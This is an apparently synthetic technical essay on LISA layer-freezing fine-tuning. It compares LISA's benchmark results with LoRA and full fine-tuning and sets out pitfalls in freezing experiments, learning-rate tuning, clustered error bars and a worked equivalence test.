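Pan and colleagues' method, LISA, keeps most blocks frozen but periodically changes which ones. Every $K$ steps, it freezes all the blocks, then picks $\gamma$ of them at random to train with AdamW. It always trains the embeddings and the output matrix. For the 7B models, Pan and colleagues used $\gamma=2$ and $K=10$.

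LISA stands for Layerwise Importance Sampled AdamW. Pan and colleagues had noticed that in LoRA training the embeddings or the output matrix had far larger weight norms than the blocks between them, often by a factor of hundreds. LISA therefore always trains those two parts and gives every block the same chance of being trained, rather than ranking the blocks by importance.

In a model with 32 blocks, each block trains for a sixteenth of the steps on average. In a run of 122 steps, the length of some of their tests, the program makes 13 draws. The chance that a given block never trains is $(30/32)^{13}$, or about 43%, so a short LISA run also leaves much of the network at its starting values. A variant in *Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* (2026) trains every block before repeating any and rescales the gradients. It scored about 0.2 points higher than LISA on each of three image datasets.

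The table shows MT-Bench grades after instruction tuning.

| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 1.25 | 1.90 | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Llama 2-7B | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.75 | 4.94 |
| Llama 2-70B | 5.19 | 6.10 | 6.25 | 6.72 |

LISA has the best grade in every row. On Llama 2-7B, it used 23 GB of memory, the same as LoRA at rank 128, and ran each step almost 2.9 times as fast as full fine-tuning. Its MMLU scores on the three smaller models were 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than those of full fine-tuning, a difference of about two standard errors at most. On the 70B model, full fine-tuning was clearly better at mathematics, scoring 67.1% on GSM8K compared with 61.1% for LISA.

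Pan and colleagues also tested keeping the same randomly chosen blocks throughout training. On MT-Bench, three such runs on Llama 2-7B scored between 4.60 and 4.67, and three ordinary LISA runs scored between 4.89 and 4.94. The two groups do not overlap, so changing the blocks probably helps. However, all six runs used the same 80 questions, and a gap of 0.29 is only about 1.7 standard errors under the assumption used earlier for MT-Bench.

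The LISA paper suggests that LISA beats full fine-tuning because restricting the trainable layers acts like dropout. In a test with a tenth of the data held out, LISA's validation loss followed its training loss and showed no overfitting. But the models made only one pass through the data, so full fine-tuning had little opportunity to memorise it either. The learning rate may also explain LISA's advantage. For full fine-tuning of all four models in the table, the best rate found in the search was 0.000005, the lowest one tested, so an even lower rate might have improved the baseline.

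Later tests are less favourable to LISA. *GRASS* (Tian, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on arithmetic and averaged their scores across six tests. On Llama 2-7B, LISA scored 56.6, LoRA 58.8 and full fine-tuning 60.5, and the order was the same on Gemma-2B. On TinyLlama, LISA matched full fine-tuning (33.6 against 33.5) and beat LoRA. On commonsense questions in *MISA*, LISA scored 85.9, LoRA 82.5 and full fine-tuning 86.7. Both papers promote rival methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune LISA carefully. Neither result concerns open conversation.

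LISA also used 56.3 GB of memory in the *MISA* comparison, while LoRA used 35.7 GB. This is partly because Llama 3 has a large vocabulary. LISA always trains the embeddings and output matrix, which hold about 1.05 billion weights in Llama 3-8B, compared with 0.26 billion in Llama 2-7B.

Changing the active blocks creates a further problem, because AdamW keeps running averages for each weight it trains. Keeping the averages for every block on the GPU uses much of the memory the method was meant to save. Moving them to CPU memory slows training unless the transfers overlap with computation, as they do in Tian and colleagues' method. Discarding them means each block must rebuild its averages every time it becomes active.

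### Faults that an ordinary log can miss

The most reliable way to freeze a matrix is to mark it as untrainable and leave it out of the optimiser. Some programs compute all the gradients and set the unwanted ones to zero, but AdamW still applies weight decay to those weights. Each step multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value Shi and colleagues used, 1,000 steps shrink the weights by 0.1% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and by almost 10% at a learning rate of 0.001.

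Momentum can also move a weight whose gradient is zero, if the weight was trained earlier. AdamW's average of past gradients shrinks by a tenth per step, so a weight that had been moving steadily moves about as far as it would in nine more ordinary steps. This matters for methods like LISA that freeze blocks partway through training.

Comparing the frozen weights before and after training reveals both faults, because the two sets should match bit for bit. Another sign is that memory use does not fall, since the program is still storing gradients and averages for every weight. Methods that freeze individual weights often have to zero their gradients, because standard software freezes or trains whole matrices. These methods should then restore the original values after every step, and they may save no memory.

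Tied embeddings cause a different error. Llama 2-7B has separate matrices for its input embeddings and its output, but many small models, including Llama-3.2-1B, use one matrix for both, so freezing or training the output does the same to the embeddings. If the shared matrix is trainable, the backward pass must run all the way down to the embeddings, even when the lower blocks are frozen. A step time that stays high after freezing those blocks is therefore a sign that the embeddings may still be training. A program that counts the shared matrix twice will also report too many trainable weights, so it should count each distinct matrix once.

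A learning rate tuned only for full fine-tuning puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends a rate about ten times higher for LoRA and warns that people often keep the full fine-tuning rate by mistake. The best rate for LISA was also ten times that of full fine-tuning on all four models in the table above. When Pan and colleagues varied the number of active blocks on GSM8K, two blocks did best at the highest rate they tried and 16 did best at the lowest.

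Tuning the learning rate can remove an apparent advantage. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared standard LoRA with nine variants that had been reported as substantial improvements. Once the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, the best scores of all ten were within 1 to 2% of each other. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search is too narrow and should continue in that direction until the score gets worse.

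Aguilar's estimates for bf16 suggest that low-precision rounding can freeze weights that are supposed to train. When this happens, the "full fine-tuning" baseline is partly frozen too.

Counting the trainable weights that are identical before and after training can reveal this problem. If the program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, the count should use that copy, because small changes may not appear in the 16-bit version. Keeping a 32-bit copy is also the usual remedy. Two alternatives are stochastic rounding and Kahan compensation, which saves the part of an update lost to rounding and adds it to the next one. In *What Should We Freeze?*, the advantage of selected over random freezing was nearly the same with both alternatives (0.076 and 0.074).

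### The comparison runs

The untouched model should be evaluated first, because its scores are the baseline for judging retention and it needs no training. Full fine-tuning and LoRA should each run at their own best learning rate. If the claim is about retention, full fine-tuning at a deliberately low learning rate is also worth including. In Aguilar's image classifier, such a run preserved more of the original skill than freezing the best-selected 40% of the units, which kept only 18.5% accuracy even with the connections into those units cut.

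Freezing randomly chosen matrices tests whether the method's selection matters. This control should also match the method's number of trainable weights, but a random draw of 56 matrices from Llama 2-7B may not, because a feed-forward matrix is more than twice the size of an attention matrix. Drawing the same number of matrices of each type solves this. If the method froze ten query matrices and six up matrices, the control freezes ten random query matrices and six random up matrices. In LoRA experiments, another run can raise the rank of the remaining additions to restore the original number of trainable weights, which shows whether a difference comes from the placement of the weights or from their number.

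A reasonable minimum is to try four learning rates for each of the three methods in short runs, then do 16 complete runs: five seeds each for full fine-tuning and the frozen method, three for LoRA, and three random draws. One or two complete runs are enough to check for serious damage, but not to support a claim of improvement.

Shi and colleagues scored each model three times and averaged the results. This reduces noise in the answers and grades, but only repeating the training can show how a second training run would score.

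### Error bars and the acceptable loss

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error of each score and, for each pair of models compared, the difference between their scores, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. It also recommends clustered standard errors when some items are related, such as the two turns of an MT-Bench conversation. MT-Bench's 80 conversations produce 160 grades, but the second grade in each conversation depends partly on the first. Treating all 160 as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.4.

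The error can be much larger when an evaluation samples many answers to each question. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, correct clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

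The same work on disposition drift uses two safeguards that suit freezing experiments. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A freezing experiment could apply this test to two full fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed. If the procedure often finds a difference between such runs, its error bars are too narrow. The second safeguard is to decide in advance how large a difference still counts as equivalent.

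Suppose someone freezes a quarter of a model to save resources and will accept a loss of up to 1 MMLU point compared with full fine-tuning. They accept the frozen model if the whole uncertainty interval for the difference is above −1, and reject it if the whole interval is below −1. If the interval contains −1, the test is inconclusive, and they need more seeds or questions. To claim that freezing improves the model, they need an interval entirely above zero. A "not statistically significant" difference doesn't justify accepting the model, because a small or noisy test can miss a large loss.

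### A worked decision

Suppose that five pairs of runs, each pair with the same seed, give these differences in MMLU between the frozen model and full fine-tuning: −0.6, +0.1, −0.4, 0.0 and −0.1 points. The average is −0.2 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.29. Let the paired standard error from the choice of questions be 0.27 points, as it was for 10% disagreement. The combined standard error is

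$$SE=\sqrt{SE_{questions}^2+\frac{s^2}{n_{seeds}}}=\sqrt{0.27^2+\frac{0.29^2}{5}}\approx0.30$$

Two standard errors on either side give an interval from −0.8 to +0.4. The frozen model passes, but the result does not show that freezing improved MMLU. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of $s$, so a stricter calculation uses a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 2 for the part of the error that depends on $s$. This moves the lower limit to −0.85, which does not change the decision. The formula is already slightly cautious, because part of the disagreement on individual questions is seed noise that averages out over five pairs.

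With only the first pair, the difference would have been −0.6. If the standard deviation between seeds were known from earlier work, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.27^2+0.29^2}$, or 0.40, and the interval would run from −1.4 to +0.2, making the result inconclusive. Even without the variation between seeds, the lower limit would have been −1.14.

The fewer questions a test has, the harder it is to tell whether one model is better than another. After training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, Shi and colleagues report that freezing a quarter of the matrices raised the score on one competition from 13.33% to 16.67%. The competition has 30 problems, so the model solved five instead of four. On a larger set of 500 problems, the score rose from 77% to 79%, a gain of ten problems. If the two models disagreed on 15% of the problems, that gain is little more than one standard error.

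Testing conversational ability takes more prompts than the 80 in MT-Bench. If the largest acceptable loss is 0.2 points and the differences in grade have a standard deviation of 1.5, two standard errors come to 0.34 points with 80 prompts. The frozen model would then fail even if its average grade equaled the baseline's. About 225 prompts would bring two standard errors down to 0.2. A method that does no harm would need about 450 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing, before allowing for variation between seeds.
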